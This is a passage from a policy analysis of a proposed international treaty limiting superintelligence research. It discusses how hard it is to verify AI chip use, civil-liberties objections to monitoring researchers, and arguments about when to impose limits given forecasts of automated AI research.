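| It has declared all of its AI chips | Only partly, because existing chips are hard to trace |
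| Its chips are running old models and not training new ones | Only with inspectors on site |
| Its researchers have stopped improving algorithms | Hardly at all |

Chips are already hard to trace. In late 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over allegations that restricted chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. If American officials cannot easily find out what happened to one large customer's chips, they would struggle to count every chip in another country.

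Remote checks are at an early stage. A chip might one day reliably report whether it is training a model, but Scher and colleagues warn that owners could probably get around current designs if inspectors do not know where the chips are. The researchers would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access. Neither government is likely to accept such access soon, because the same data centres may hold military work and commercial secrets.

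IFP wants the United States to develop better verification methods before it needs them. CAISI and industry would form a consortium to build prototypes, test them on real hardware and construct a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. Contestants could win prizes for breaking or improving the methods. The US government would also use its existing AI talks with China to draft shared guidelines for managing very rapid progress and to prepare ways of checking compliance.

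Verification can miss some violations as long as it reveals a dangerous one early enough for the other side to respond. A country that left the treaty openly could use its existing chips at once, so the warning might be short. Scher and colleagues note that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give far more warning, perhaps a decade, but their proposal keeps the chips so that people can still use current AI.

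### The civil-liberties objection

A government that limits research must watch researchers. The treaty would let officials track people with particular skills, question them about their work and punish them for pursuing certain ideas. It would also concentrate most of the powerful computers in facilities that governments monitor. China, which would share control of the treaty, already uses surveillance against its political critics.

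Limits on superintelligence research could do harm beyond that field. Researchers unsure what the limits cover might avoid related subjects that are safe and useful, including safety research, which often requires work on capable models. Officials might also use their powers over computers and researchers against journalists or political opponents. American courts could strike down some restrictions on publishing, but other countries give researchers less protection.

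Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their plan could help an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people, might have unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal authority, shared control between countries and openness about how officials use their powers.

That reply is strong only if superintelligence is fairly likely and its owners could control it. Otherwise people would accept definite surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that might never come. The danger of extinction is a separate argument for the treaty, but it does not make the surveillance harder to abuse.

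The objection is much weaker against narrower limits. A cap on automated research in a handful of companies would not require officials to watch university scientists or inspect small computers. A waiting period before a model could build its successors would restrict how a company used the model, and the company's staff could still write and publish what they liked.

### The case against waiting

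People who favor waiting usually argue that officials will know more later. Supporters of early limits reply that the limits may no longer work by then.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons. AI chips will have spread to more places, some of them secret. Better algorithms will allow dangerous models to run or train on fewer chips. And once someone has trained a model that can automate AI research, governments will have to control how people use it as well as how they train new models. Scher and colleagues designed the treaty to stop AI before that point. Only a year later, METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, so a treaty signed now would probably need those more intrusive controls on use.

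Timing is also a problem for the bills. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. It also cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become about six times as long during the 18-month delay (2^(18/7) ≈ 5.9). Wiblin thinks full automation might begin as early as the summer of 2027, and that limits need to be in place within nine months.

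These forecasts could easily be wrong. If automation levels off, an early ban would sacrifice useful research to prevent something that was not going to happen. Early limits could also use the wrong measure. For example, the treaty's fixed thresholds would be the wrong measure if a new kind of AI needed far less computing power. People can argue at almost any time that it will soon be too late, so that argument alone cannot settle when to act.

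This argument supports building the means to enforce a limit more than it supports imposing one now. Officials need time to hire experts, trace chips and test verification methods, and they can do all of this without forbidding any research. Congress could also give the commerce secretary emergency powers before agreeing on permanent thresholds, as the SAFE AI Act would. To guard against mistakes, Congress could make each emergency order expire after a fixed period unless a court or Congress renewed it, although a company might then wait for the order to expire.
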